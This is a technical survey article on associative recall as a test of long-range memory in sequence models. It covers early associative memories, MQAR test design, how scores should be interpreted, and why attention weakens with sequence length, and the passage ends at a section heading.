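# Associative recall as a test of long-range memory in sequence models

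## The task, its origins and the models it compares

Associative recall is a small artificial task for sequence models, the neural networks that process text, sound or other data in order. All large language models are sequence models. In the task, a model reads a list of key-value pairs, then receives one of the keys again and must return its value. To compare architectures, researchers train several kinds of network on the same lists, make the lists longer or delay the question, and see where accuracy drops.

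When a model is given the sequence A 4 B 3 C 6, followed by B, the correct answer is 3, the value paired with B. The letters are keys, the digits are values, and the second B is the query. Each letter or digit is a token, the unit in which a model reads its input (in a language model, a word or a piece of one). The load is the number of pairs the model has to hold at once, in this case 3. The gap is the number of tokens between the matching pair, B 3, and the query. It is 2 here, because C and 6 stand between them. Load and gap can vary separately. Adding a thousand filler tokens, called distractors, between the 6 and the second B raises the gap to 1,002 but leaves the load at 3.

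A model cannot pass by learning that B goes with 3, because the program that generates the data draws new pairs for every sequence, and B may come with 8 in the next one. The weights (the parameters that training adjusts and that then stay fixed) can store only a procedure for finding the earlier occurrence of the query and copying what was beside it. In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) trained models on 100,000 letter-and-digit strings much like the one above. There are about 3.6 billion such strings with four pairs, even without counting the choice of query, so almost every test string is new to the model.

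A model can still be right a third of the time without linking any key to any value, by picking at random among the digits that have occurred (4, 3 and 6). The chance level is the accuracy of the best strategy of this kind, and it matters when interpreting some of the older results.

### From associative memories to a test for language models

Associative recall is much older than the task that tests it. An associative memory retrieves an item using a cue stored with it, rather than by its location as ordinary computer memory does. In the late 1960s several researchers were asking how a brain might do this, and some used the hologram as a model. *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969) proposed a simpler design called an associative net, a grid of input lines and output lines with an on-off switch at every crossing. To store a pair, one sends pulses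 along the input lines that represent the cue and the output lines that represent the response. Wherever two active lines cross, the switch turns on and stays on. To recall the response, one sends pulses along the cue's input lines alone, and an output line fires only if a pulse reaches it from every active input line.

All the pairs share one set of switches, so a crowded grid makes mistakes when a line outside the response happens to have all the relevant switches on. In *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (1971), Willshaw calculated that the grid can store at most 0.69 bits per switch, with about half the switches on. Willshaw's distinction between local and distributed stores is still useful for sorting models. Each location in a local store serves one message, whereas many messages share each location in a distributed store, so the record of one can distort another.

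*Correlation Matrix Memories* (Kohonen, 1972) replaced the switches with numbers. The memory is a matrix. To store a pair, one multiplies every entry of the value vector by every entry of the key vector and adds the resulting table (the outer product) to the matrix. Multiplying the matrix by a key then returns that key's value, plus a contribution from every other stored value in proportion to the overlap between its key and the one being looked up. Kohonen called these extra contributions crosstalk. They vanish when the keys are all at right angles to each other. Much of the modern work on models with a fixed-size memory is about this kind of matrix and its crosstalk.

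A decade later, Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described the best-known of the early memories, a network of on-off neurons that settles into a stored pattern when started near it. A fragment such as "& Wannier, (1941)" could therefore retrieve a whole journal reference. A network of N neurons held about 0.15 N patterns before errors became severe. In simulations with 100 neurons, five patterns were almost always exactly recoverable. With fifteen, about half came back with fewer than five wrong bits, and the rest drifted to quite different states. Adding patterns beyond capacity made all of them irretrievable unless the network had some way to forget. Hopfield noted that capping the strength of each connection would let old patterns fade while keeping recent ones retrievable.

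In all these devices a person chose the storage rule. In *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), Graves, Wayne and Danihelka asked whether a network could learn to store and look things up from examples alone. Their machine joins a neural controller to an external memory matrix that it reads and writes. One of the tests, called associative recall, differed slightly from the version with letters and digits above. The network received a list of two to six items, each made of three random six-bit vectors, then received one item again and had to produce the item that followed it. The machine reached near-zero error within about 30,000 training episodes, while an LSTM (long short-term memory) had not reached zero error after a million. The LSTM was then the standard recurrent network, which carries its past in a fixed-length vector and uses gates to control what it keeps. One version of the machine was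 also nearly perfect on lists of twelve items, twice the longest in training. A re-implementation, *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018), found the same contrast between the machine and the LSTM over ten training runs per model.

Graves and colleagues worked out what their machine had learned by inspecting its memory. It wrote a compressed summary of each item, matched the query against the summaries by content, then moved one place along from the match and read. Transformers do something very similar, finding a match and then moving to its neighbour.

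The letter-and-digit strings come from Ba and colleagues, who gave an ordinary recurrent network a second, fast-changing memory in the form of a matrix. At every step the network shrinks this matrix by a constant factor and adds the outer product of its current state with itself, which is Kohonen's rule plus decay. They pointed out that reading from the matrix gives exactly the same result as adding up all the earlier states, each weighted by its age and its similarity to the current state. A decaying matrix is thus a kind of attention to the recent past. At their decay factor of 0.95 per step, a state from 50 steps back keeps about 8 per cent of its weight.

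With 20 hidden units, the LSTM in that study got 61 per cent of answers wrong and the fast-weight network 2 per cent. With 50 units the LSTM's error fell below 2 per cent, and with 100 it made no errors. So an LSTM could do the task when the strings were short and the network was large enough. Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Learning to update Auto-associative Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, then made the strings longer, testing lengths of 9, 30 and 50 characters with 50 hidden units in every model. Their own model, WeiNet, differs from the fast-weight network mainly in that it learns how quickly each entry of the matrix decays, whereas the fast-weight network uses one fixed rate for all entries.

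| Accuracy on the test strings | Length 9 | Length 30 | Length 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 25.6% | 20.5% |
| Fast weights | 100% | 100% | 20.8% |
| WeiNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Naming the commonest digit (estimate) | 38% | 24% | 20% |

The last row gives the expected accuracy of a model that ignores the query and names whichever digit has appeared most often. It is calculated from the set-up described in *Rotational Unit of Memory* (Dangovski, Jing and Soljačić, 2017), which repeated the comparison. That set-up has ten possible digits and half as many pairs as characters. After 5,000 passes through the training data, the LSTM scored 20.5 per cent, about the same as this baseline, so it showed no recall. A sequence of fifty characters, or about 25 pairs, was long in 2017.

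Dangovski and colleagues blamed the LSTM's failure on insufficient memory capacity. That may be right for the LSTM, but it can't explain the fast-weight network's failure, because that network's 50-by-50 matrix is the same size as WeiNet's. Doubling the fast-weight network's hidden units to 100 did not help at length 50, but giving it the learned update rule raised its accuracy to nearly 100 per cent. *Fast Weight Long Short-Term Memory* (2018) reports better results for the fast-weight network with a different decay and learning rate, although the network still failed on a harder and longer version of the task. A low score at a given length can therefore come from a memory that is too small, a poor update rule, or training that went badly. Much of the later literature has the same ambiguity.

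The transformer, introduced in 2017 and built around attention, seemed for a while to solve the problem because it keeps every past token available. Recall became a research topic again in 2022 through the study of language models. Olsson and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that much of a transformer's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt depends on induction heads. An induction head is a learned circuit that performs almost exactly the associative recall task: having seen A followed by B, it predicts B when A appears again. If the argument holds, an architecture that fails the toy task would probably be a poor choice for modelling language. Researchers still study how the circuit forms, and Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified transformer, the training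 time before induction heads emerge grows with the square of the context length.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used the task as a design test. It trained two-layer models on sequences of 20 tokens, shorter than the strings on which the LSTM had failed, with a chance level of 25 per cent. Attention scored 100 per cent, while two existing alternatives, S4D and Gated State Spaces, scored 86 and 78 per cent. Fu and colleagues concluded that these alternatives lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular token and to compare tokens across the sequence. They designed a layer called H3 to do both, and it scored 99.8 per cent.

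H3 also did much better than its predecessors on real text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better, was 21.0, against 20.6 for a transformer, 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 24.9 for S4D. Even among these four models, better recall did not always mean better results on text, since S4D beat Gated State Spaces at recall but had higher perplexity. Still, the experiment took little compute and had led to a better layer, and other designers adopted the method. The usual form of the task today is multi-query associative recall (MQAR), with many queries per sequence and a vocabulary of thousands of tokens.

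### Attention, long convolutions and fixed-state models

The compute that attention needs grows with the square of the sequence length. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (Tiezzi, Casoni and colleagues, 2024) traces the revival of recurrent models largely to that fact. Hazy Research, the Stanford group behind H3, gave an example in a 2023 post: going from 32,000 tokens to 64,000 quadruples the compute for the attention layers. The group hoped that models with near-linear scaling would reach contexts of millions of tokens, "or maybe even a billion". A context that long is useful only if the model can find information in it, and recall is the simplest test of whether it can.

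**Attention.** From each token, an attention layer computes three vectors: a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. (The names overlap confusingly with those of the task. In attention every token has all three, distractors included.) The output at position $i$ is an average of the value vectors so far, weighted by how well each key vector matches the current query vector:

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j}}$$

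Dividing the exponentials by their sum gives the softmax weights, which let one good match outweigh many poor ones. In the example, a layer that has learned to attach the key B to the token 3 can give nearly all the weight to that position when B appears again. The layer compares each token with every earlier one, so a sequence of N tokens needs on the order of N² comparisons. While generating text, the model also has to keep the key and value vectors of all past tokens. This key-value cache grows in proportion to the sequence's length, and the model reads through it for each new token. In Willshaw's terms, the cache is a local store, because each new token gets its own place and overwrites nothing.

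**Long convolutions.** A long convolution also forms a weighted sum over the past, but the weights come from a learned filter $f$ that depends only on distance. In practice a gate $g$, computed from the current token, multiplies the result entry by entry:

$$y_i = g_i \odot \sum_{j \le i} f_{i-j}\, u_j$$

Here $u_j$ is the input at position $j$. The filter treats a token 40 places back the same way whatever that token is, so the sum alone cannot pick out B, and any dependence on content has to come through the gates. For this reason Hyena, the 2023 successor to H3 from the same group, stacks several rounds of filtering and gating. The fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm, computes the whole convolution in about N log N steps, so doubling the sequence from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 multiplies the work by a little over two. Graphics processors handle Fourier transforms badly, which reduces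 the speed advantage at short lengths. Hazy Research reported that Hyena was slightly slower than a transformer at 2,000 tokens and much faster only on longer sequences. The formula as written also needs all the past inputs for every new output, so a model that generates text one token at a time has to store them, and that store grows with the sequence just as a cache does.

**Fixed-state models.** The third family keeps no list of past tokens. It folds each one into a memory of constant size and then discards it. In the simplest form, close to what the literature calls linear attention, the memory is a matrix $S$:

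$$S_i = \lambda\, S_{i-1} + k_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad o_i = q_i^{\top} S_i$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets the rate of decay, and $\lambda = 1$ means no decay. The matrix is the same as Kohonen's, but the network now learns which key and value vectors to write to it. State space models, the other large branch, come from control theory and update a state vector by a similar linear rule. If the coefficients of that rule are fixed, one can unroll it into a filter, so models such as S4D belong to both families. They train as long convolutions and generate text as recurrent networks. Newer models such as Mamba (2023) let the update depend on the token, so they can store information selectively but can no longer train as convolutions.

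A fixed-state model does the same amount of computation for every token, so total compute grows linearly with length, and memory during generation does not grow. *Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) still gives this efficiency as the main reason to prefer such models to transformers. In a transformer, the cache for a single attention head with vectors of 128 entries holds about 16.8 million numbers after 65,536 tokens. A 128-by-128 state holds 16,384, roughly a thousandth as many, and the model must fit every pair it may later have to return into that same state.

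## How the test is built and what a longer sequence changes

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced the multi-query version of the task (MQAR) in *Zoology* in December 2023. They wanted to explain why models built from long convolutions and gates solved the existing recall tests perfectly but lagged behind attention at repeating names and phrases from earlier in real text. The existing tests had one query per sequence, always at the same place, and a vocabulary of at most 40 tokens. MQAR imitates the conditions of real text, where a language model has to perform several recalls in one pass, at different places, with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. A news article, for example, may mention both a person's full name and a date twice.

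### Building a sequence

A short program writes the data. Details differ between papers, but the program usually goes through these steps:

1. Split the vocabulary into two halves, one for keys and one for values. The original experiments used 8,192 tokens, which gives 4,096 of each.
2. Draw a set of distinct keys and give each one a random value.
3. Write the pairs one after another at the start of the sequence.
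4. Show every key once more, in a new order, at positions chosen at random from the rest of the sequence. These are the queries.
5. Fill the empty positions with padding.
6. At each query, set the paired value as the target. Ignore the model's output everywhere else.

With four pairs and 20 tokens, an input and its target might look like this (a dash marks an output that does not count):

```
input    D 7 A 2 F 9 C 4 A 5 C 0 3 8 F 1 6 2 D 8
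target   - - - - - - - - 2 - 4 - - - 9 - - - 7 -
```

At the ninth token the model reads A for the second time and must output 2. The next input token, 5, is only padding, so it does not reveal the answer. The gaps for the four queries are 4, 2, 8 and 16 tokens.

The formal definition is broader than the program. Take a sequence $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ of tokens from a vocabulary $C$. For every position $i \ge 1$, the model must check whether the same token has occurred before, and if it has, output the token that followed it:

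$$\text{if } x_i = x_j \text{ for some } j < i, \quad \text{then } y_i = x_{j+1}.$$

Taken literally, the definition also requires an answer at the second 2 in the example, where the correct output would be F, the token after the first 2. The program does not score that position. The definition also doesn't specify which match counts when a token has occurred several times, followed by different tokens. The program mostly avoids this ambiguity by putting each key in only one pair. For their proofs, Arora and colleagues use a more general form in which every step $i$ has a key $k_i$, a value $v_i$ and a query $q_i$, and the model must output $v_j$ if $q_i$ equals some earlier $k_j$.

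The choice of padding affects the difficulty. If the program pads with zeros, every token that matters stands out, and a model can learn to rely on that. *DART* (2026) therefore pads with random tokens, as do Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*. The noisy version of *Tasklets* (2026), a set of small tests for new architectures, inserts distractors from a separate vocabulary with a noise probability of 0.3. Some of them fall between a key and its value, so the value is not always the next token.

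### What grows with the sequence

A plot of accuracy against length can come from quite different experiments. One common design makes the pairs a fixed share of the tokens, so longer sequences contain more pairs to remember. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) always makes the sequence six times as long as the number of pairs. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (Cao, 2026) uses a ratio of four, which means 128 pairs at 512 tokens and 1,024 pairs at 4,096. Four is the lowest ratio that the layout in *DART* allows, because each pair takes two tokens and each query takes two more (the key and the padding after it). If accuracy falls with length in an experiment of this type, the extra pairs may explain the whole drop, with no effect from distance.

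Other designs keep the number of pairs fixed and lengthen the sequence. *MassAlloc Attention* (2026) uses 256 pairs while the sequence grows from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, use sequences of 64 to 512 tokens that contain only four pairs, followed by a long run of distractors and then a single query. The gap between the pairs and the query is therefore nearly as long as the sequence.

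*MassAlloc Attention* places many of its queries soon after the pairs. Arora and colleagues found that repeated phrases in real text tend to recur close together, so their program favours short distances, and many later experiments have copied the rule. In *MassAlloc Attention*, the probability of a query at position $t$ after the pairs is proportional to $t^{-0.99}$. If the program shows the 256 pairs once, they fill the first 512 tokens, and about half of the queries fall in the first 500 of the remaining 7,680 positions. At least half of the gaps between a pair and its query in an 8,192-token sequence are therefore shorter than about 1,000 tokens, and a model could get a respectable score without remembering anything for much longer than that.

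Longer sequences can also contain more repetition. *Screening Is Enough* (Nakanishi, 2026) introduced ABCDigits, a retrieval test that pairs letters with digits. It uses 26 letters at every length, so a longer input repeats the same pairs more often. The best-known test at extreme lengths, in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), had a vocabulary of 30 for sequences of up to 131,000 tokens, so it must repeat itself too. Repetition gives a model many chances to store each pair. The last copy may also be close to the query, in which case the model only needs to recall the pair over a short distance, however long the input is.

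Researchers also have to decide which sequence lengths to train on. *Hyena Hierarchy* trains a new model for each length, which tests whether the architecture can learn the task at that length. Cao tests length extrapolation by training a model at 512 tokens and testing it on sequences up to eight times as long. A model with enough memory can still fail this test because it hasn't been trained to use that memory over longer sequences. From each training run, Cao kept the checkpoint with the highest total accuracy over all four test lengths, so the longer sequences influenced which model was selected, even though it hadn't trained on them. *Memory by Design* (2026) trains on a mixture of lengths up to 256 tokens, with up to 64 pairs, and tests at up to 1,024 tokens with 256 pairs.

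The table compares the settings of six experiments.

| Experiment | Tokens | Distinct pairs | What rises along the axis | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hyena Hierarchy* | 30,000 to 131,000 | At most 30 | Repetition | New model for each length |
| Arora and colleagues, varying length | 64 to 512 | Held constant | Gap | New model for each length |
| Arora and colleagues, varying load | 256 | 8 to 64 | Load | New model for each load |
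| *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* | Six per pair | Four settings, including 48 and 64 | Load and gap | New model for each load |
| *Memory by Design* | 64 to 1,024 | 4 to 256 | Load and gap | Mixture, up to 256 tokens and 64 pairs |
| Cao | 512 to 4,096 | 128 to 1,024 | Load and gap | 512 tokens, up to 128 pairs |

An accuracy "at 4,096 tokens" thus measures recall of 1,024 pairs in Cao's test and 256 in *MassAlloc Attention*, while an ABCDigits prompt of that length would hold 26. In Cao's design, the load and the gap both grow as the length becomes less familiar to the model, so the curve alone cannot show which of the three lowered accuracy.

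Separating the effects of sequence length from those of load, the number of key-value pairs, requires holding some factors constant. Arora and colleagues varied length and load in separate experiments because they expected convolutions to struggle with the number of different gaps in a sequence, and recurrent models with the number of pairs. *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* (2026) varies the load from 4 to 32 pairs while keeping the length at 128 tokens, and tests extrapolation to 256 tokens separately. *Double-Take* (2026) separately tests how many associations a memory can hold, whether the model can bind a key to a value at another position, and whether the association remains available over a distance.

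### Reading the scores

Most papers report the share of queries that the model answers correctly. Vocabulary size is a poor guide to the chance level, because a model can restrict its guesses to the values in the context. If those values all differ, such a guess is right 25 per cent of the time with four pairs, 1.6 per cent with 64 and 0.1 per cent with 1,024, however large the vocabulary is. A blind guess among 4,096 possible values would be right 0.02 per cent of the time. When the number of pairs rises with sequence length, the chance level therefore falls, and some of the drop in accuracy would occur even in a model that never linked a key to a value.

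Chance is higher if values can repeat. Suppose there are $K$ pairs and the program draws each value independently from $v$ possibilities. A model that names the value of a randomly chosen pair may hit the right pair, or a wrong pair that happens to have the same value, so its expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{1}{v}.$$

In the multi-query test of Boesch and Wee, with 26 possible values and up to 32 pairs, this comes to 6.8 per cent at the highest load. A model that always names the most common value in the sequence would get about 12 per cent, although they describe the 6.8 per cent strategy as the strongest without binding.

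Their four-pair test with distractors is a more serious case. Boesch and Wee give its chance level as 1 in 54, or 1.9 per cent, because there are 54 possible values. But the four pairs always come first, so a model could name one of those four values and be right about 26 per cent of the time. Boesch and Wee give that figure for a variant of the test, and by the definition of chance used here it is the right baseline for both. A model that scores 2 per cent has not learned to pick out the four pairs, which is a more basic skill than matching a key to its value.

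At the other end of the scale, a score close to 100 per cent can hide a good many failures. Suppose a model answers each query correctly 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. The probability that it gets all 64 queries in a sequence right is

$$0.99^{64} \approx 0.53.$$

For 256 queries the figure is about 8 per cent. To get all 64 right in 99 sequences out of 100, the model would need an accuracy of about 99.98 per cent per query. Errors probably cluster in the harder sequences, which would leave more sequences free of errors than this calculation suggests, but how the errors are spread can't be determined from accuracy per query.

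Averages over training runs can also mislead. In *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention*, the baseline model has a mean accuracy of 60.9 per cent at 32 pairs over five runs, with a spread of 46.7 points. Those figures are consistent with three runs at about 99 per cent and two near chance, at about 4 per cent, so there may have been no run close to the mean. Arora and colleagues avoid such averages by reporting the best accuracy over four learning rates, while *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* reports both the maximum and the mean. The best run is better evidence of what an architecture can do, but the mean is more useful to someone who can train a model only a few times.

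### Variants and controls

Several related tasks change what the model has to match or how much it has to keep. The simplest is the induction-head task, which Fu and colleagues used alongside associative recall. A special marker appears once among ordinary tokens and again at the end, and the model must output whatever followed it the first time. The load is one, and the key is the same in every sequence, so the model can learn in advance which token to match. Copying tasks require the model to reproduce a whole string in order, so every token is part of the load. Selective copying mixes distractors into the string, which the model must leave out.

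Haystack retrieval hides a small amount of information in a long input, as in the test by Boesch and Wee. The name comes from the needle-in-a-haystack test for language models, which Greg Kamradt introduced in 2023. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives a formal version with a single query. The program scatters the pairs among filler tokens from the same vocabulary and puts a special marker before each pair. Without these markers, nothing would distinguish a pair from two adjacent filler tokens. The input ends with a query marker and one of the keys.

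In another test by Boesch and Wee, the distractors between the pairs and the query include decoys, which are false pairs that reuse the real keys with new values. The correct answer is the value that came first. A model cannot filter out the decoys based on the tokens alone. A memory that replaces the old value whenever a key recurs would return the wrong answer, although replacing it would be sensible in many practical settings.

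In joint recall, the correct value for a key depends on the context. Zhan, Zhao and colleagues give the example of "pay with", which should lead to "dollar" in the United States and "pound" in the United Kingdom (*Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention*, 2025). In the synthetic version, a context token opens each block of key-value pairs. Each query gives a context and a key, and the model must return the matching value. With 10 contexts and 20 keys, the model must remember 200 associations.

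Keys can also be longer than one token. *ZeroS* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares architectures on MAD, a suite of synthetic tests. In one MAD task, fuzzy recall, keys and values may each span several tokens. Two keys can then begin with the same token, so the model has to combine neighbouring tokens before it can compare keys. This is closer to ordinary text, where a name often takes up several tokens.

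Boesch and Wee check whether a model that scores well is using the pairs. They take a trained model, shuffle the values in the test sequences so that every key is paired with a different value, and count how often the model still gives the old answer. A model that looks up the key will return the new value, so its score on the old answers will fall to about chance. If the model instead returned certain values because they stood out, regardless of their keys, it will keep returning them and its score will not fall.

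## How attention recalls, and why it can weaken with length

A transformer can solve associative recall with two attention heads in different layers. A head is one copy of the attention formula with its own query, key and value vectors, and a layer runs several heads side by side. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, copies the previous token into each position. The later head, called a matching head, compares the query with those copies. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformers, traces the name "induction head" for this mechanism to Elhage and colleagues in 2021.

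On the sequence A 4 B 3 C 6 B, the previous-token head adds the lower row:

```
token                A  4  B  3  C  6  B
copied predecessor   -  A  4  B  3  C  6
```

The matching head then works as follows:

1. It takes its key vectors from the lower row, so the key vector at the 3 encodes B.
2. It takes its query vectors from the upper row, so the query vector at the last B also encodes B.
3. Those two vectors match, no other key vector matches as well, and the softmax gives nearly all the weight to the position of the 3.
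4. The value vectors come from the upper row, so the head outputs 3.

The previous-token head depends only on position and the matching head only on content, so the matching head should work equally well whether the match is 4 tokens back or 40,000. But a longer sequence can disrupt either head, for different reasons.

### Why one layer is not enough

A single-layer model has no lower layer to carry information about B to the position of the 3, so the key vector there depends only on the token 3 and its position. The last B can match the earlier B, but the value vector at the earlier B encodes B itself and not the 3 that follows it.

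Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this observation into a proof. Suppose Alice has a list of $k$ bits and Bob wants one of them. Alice doesn't know which one, and only she can send a message, so her message must contain at least $k$ bits. The list can be written as a recall sequence in which Alice's bits are the values and Bob marks the key in front of the bit he wants. The attention output at the final query is a ratio of two sums. Each sum splits into a part over the values, which Alice can compute alone, and a part over the keys, which Bob can compute. If one layer could solve the task, Alice could send her parts of the sums, rounded, and Bob could finish the calculation. For $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ entries and $p$ bits of precision, that message has about $hmp$ bits, so $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion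 to the sequence length $n$. Two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads and a fixed width, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to $\log n$.

The proof does not rule out a large one-layer model that solves the task at short lengths. At 256 tokens, one head with a width of 2,048 and 16-bit numbers has $hmp = 32{,}768$. But training does not seem to produce such a solution. In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) trained one-layer attention models up to that width on MQAR, and the extra width made no difference. The models got about one pair right per sequence, which is what guessing random values from the context would achieve.

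Partway through training, the loss of these one-layer models dropped suddenly, much as it does when induction heads form in deeper models, but their accuracy hardly changed. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect a failed attempt to form that circuit. A simpler explanation is that the models had learned which tokens were values in the current sequence. With 16 pairs and 4,096 possible values, that alone would lower the loss from about 8.3 to 2.8 while leaving accuracy at about 6 per cent.

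A short convolution repairs the single layer. It mixes each token with its neighbours before the layer computes its vectors, so the key vector at the 3 can include B, as it does after a previous-token head. In Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments, adding one raised the accuracy of one-layer attention from 2 to 99 per cent. A convolution on the key vectors alone was enough, and so was one on the value vectors alone. (In the latter case the query could match the earlier B directly, provided that the filter also reached the token after it.)

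The short convolution also takes much less computation than a previous-token head, which compares each token with all earlier ones just to select the one before it. The matching head needs this full search because the match may be anywhere. Over 65,536 tokens, one head makes about 2.1 billion comparisons. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that at a million tokens, the key-value cache of most models takes up more memory than their weights. The paper treats this resource use as a separate problem from dilution, the loss of weight on any single useful token as the sequence grows. A faster implementation of attention reduces resource use but not dilution.

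### Dilution

A token's score is the dot product of its key vector with the query vector. Suppose that the token with the answer scores higher than the other $n-1$ tokens by a margin $\Delta$, and that the others all have the same score. The softmax gives the answer a weight of

$$w = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + (n-1)}.$$

Setting $w = 1-\varepsilon$ and solving for the margin gives

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{(n-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}.$$

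A weight of 0.9 requires a margin of about 6.3 among 64 tokens and 13.3 among 65,536. Each doubling of the length adds about 0.69 to the required margin. The third column of the table shows what happens when a head keeps the margin it needed for 64 tokens.

| Tokens | Margin needed for a weight of 0.9 | Weight if the margin stays at 6.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.3 | 90% |
| 1,024 | 9.1 | 36% |
| 8,192 | 11.2 | 6.5% |
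| 65,536 | 13.3 | 0.9% |

A trained model's parameters are fixed, which in practice limits how large its attention scores can get. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that, with any such limit, the softmax weights approach an even spread as the sequence grows, in the sense that their entropy approaches its maximum. A fixed softmax model therefore cannot keep its attention concentrated at every length.

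The limit can be very high, however, since a head with a margin of 20 would still give the answer 90 per cent of the weight among 54 million tokens. But training on short sequences does little to produce such a margin. At 64 tokens, a margin of 10 already yields a weight of 99.7 per cent, and a larger one would hardly lower the loss. Vasylenko and colleagues found that their models needed much more training after reaching 100 per cent accuracy at the training length, with the loss falling as low as $10^{-8}$ in some runs. The margins may still have been growing during this extra training.

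Assuming equal scores makes recall look easier for attention than it is. Real scores vary, and the highest wrong score gets closer to the right one as the number of wrong tokens grows. If the wrong scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $n$ scores is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above their mean, or 2.9$\sigma$ for 64 tokens and 4.7$\sigma$ for 65,536.

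A model can still answer correctly when the correct token has a small weight. In the last row of the table, that token still has 567 times the weight of any other single token. If the other tokens' value vectors point in many directions and largely cancel out, later layers may still read the answer from a weak signal. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies such a signal in a task where the model has to name the tokens missing from its input. In the paper's simplified transformer, which weights all tokens equally, each token's contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/length. The paper proposes rescaling the attention layer's output to a standard size, which helped on longer inputs. Rescaling enlarges the contributions of wrong tokens by the same factor, so it can help when the correct token's signal is weak, but not when the other tokens' contributions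 outweigh it.

### Distances the model has not met

Attention by itself ignores order, so most transformers add a position encoding. Many encodings break down beyond the training length for reasons that have little to do with dilution, as *TRA* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) explains. An absolute encoding learns a separate vector for each position, and a model trained on 50 tokens has never adjusted the vector for position 51. One common relative encoding learns a bonus or penalty for each distance and treats all distances beyond the longest one in training the same.

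Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which the Llama language models use, rotates pairs of entries in the query and key vectors by an angle proportional to position. The attention score then depends on the distance between the two tokens through a set of cosines. With the usual settings, the slowest pairs turn by roughly one radian per 10,000 tokens. They barely move over 64 tokens, so training on sequences of that length gives no information about the scores they produce after half a turn. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) derives upper limits on the gap between the highest and second-highest scores for RoPE heads built by hand, and concludes that these limits rule out perfect accuracy on long enough inputs for a given rotation angle.

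Vasylenko and colleagues compared the encodings on a version of MQAR in which every key and value has two tokens. They trained four-layer transformers on 32 to 64 tokens and tested them on up to 65,536. An answer counts as correct only if the model gets all four values right, which means eight tokens. These are the results with ordinary softmax attention:

| Position encoding | 64 | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 65,536 |
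|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 100% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| None | 100% | 30.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ALiBi | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 77.8% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Half ALiBi, half none | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 97.8% | 80.2% | 3.0% |

Dilution can hardly explain the collapse of RoPE at 128 tokens, because doubling the length lowers an attention weight of 90 per cent only to about 82 per cent. The strict scoring, which counts only complete answers, exaggerates the fall. A model that got about 65 per cent of single tokens right, with independent errors, would also score 3.1 per cent. But ALiBi models lost no accuracy under the same scoring.

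A simpler test in the same study helps show which step failed. The model has to output the token two places back, which is nearly the job of a previous-token head. Softmax models with RoPE, trained on 64 tokens, still did this perfectly at 256, so the failure at 128 tokens in the recall test was probably in the matching step. Without any position encoding, accuracy on the simpler test fell to 83 per cent at 128 tokens and 19 per cent at 1,024. These models have to infer position indirectly. According to Opper and colleagues, they may do so from how much the softmax has diluted the signal of some fixed token, which becomes hard to read as the sequence grows.

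ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance, which suits the previous-token head. A penalty of $m$ per token multiplies the exponentiated score of a token $d$ positions back by $e^{-md}$. These factors add up to at most $1/(1-e^{-m})$ however long the sequence is, so distant tokens cannot dilute the weight on the neighbour. But the penalty harms the matching head, because even at 0.01 per token it lowers the score of a match 10,000 tokens back by 100. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore gave half of the heads ALiBi and the other half no encoding, so that some heads could specialise in position and others in content. This change alone raised softmax accuracy at 16,384 tokens from 6.8 to 80.2 per cent.

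*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) draws a similar distinction for heads that must attend a fixed number of positions back. Absolute encodings fail at the first position outside the training range, while relative ones lose sharpness gradually through dilution. Splitting the same width among four heads instead of one also lowered the peak attention weight at length 48 from 0.69 to 0.30, because each head had fewer rotation frequencies to single out a position.

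### Scaling the scores with length

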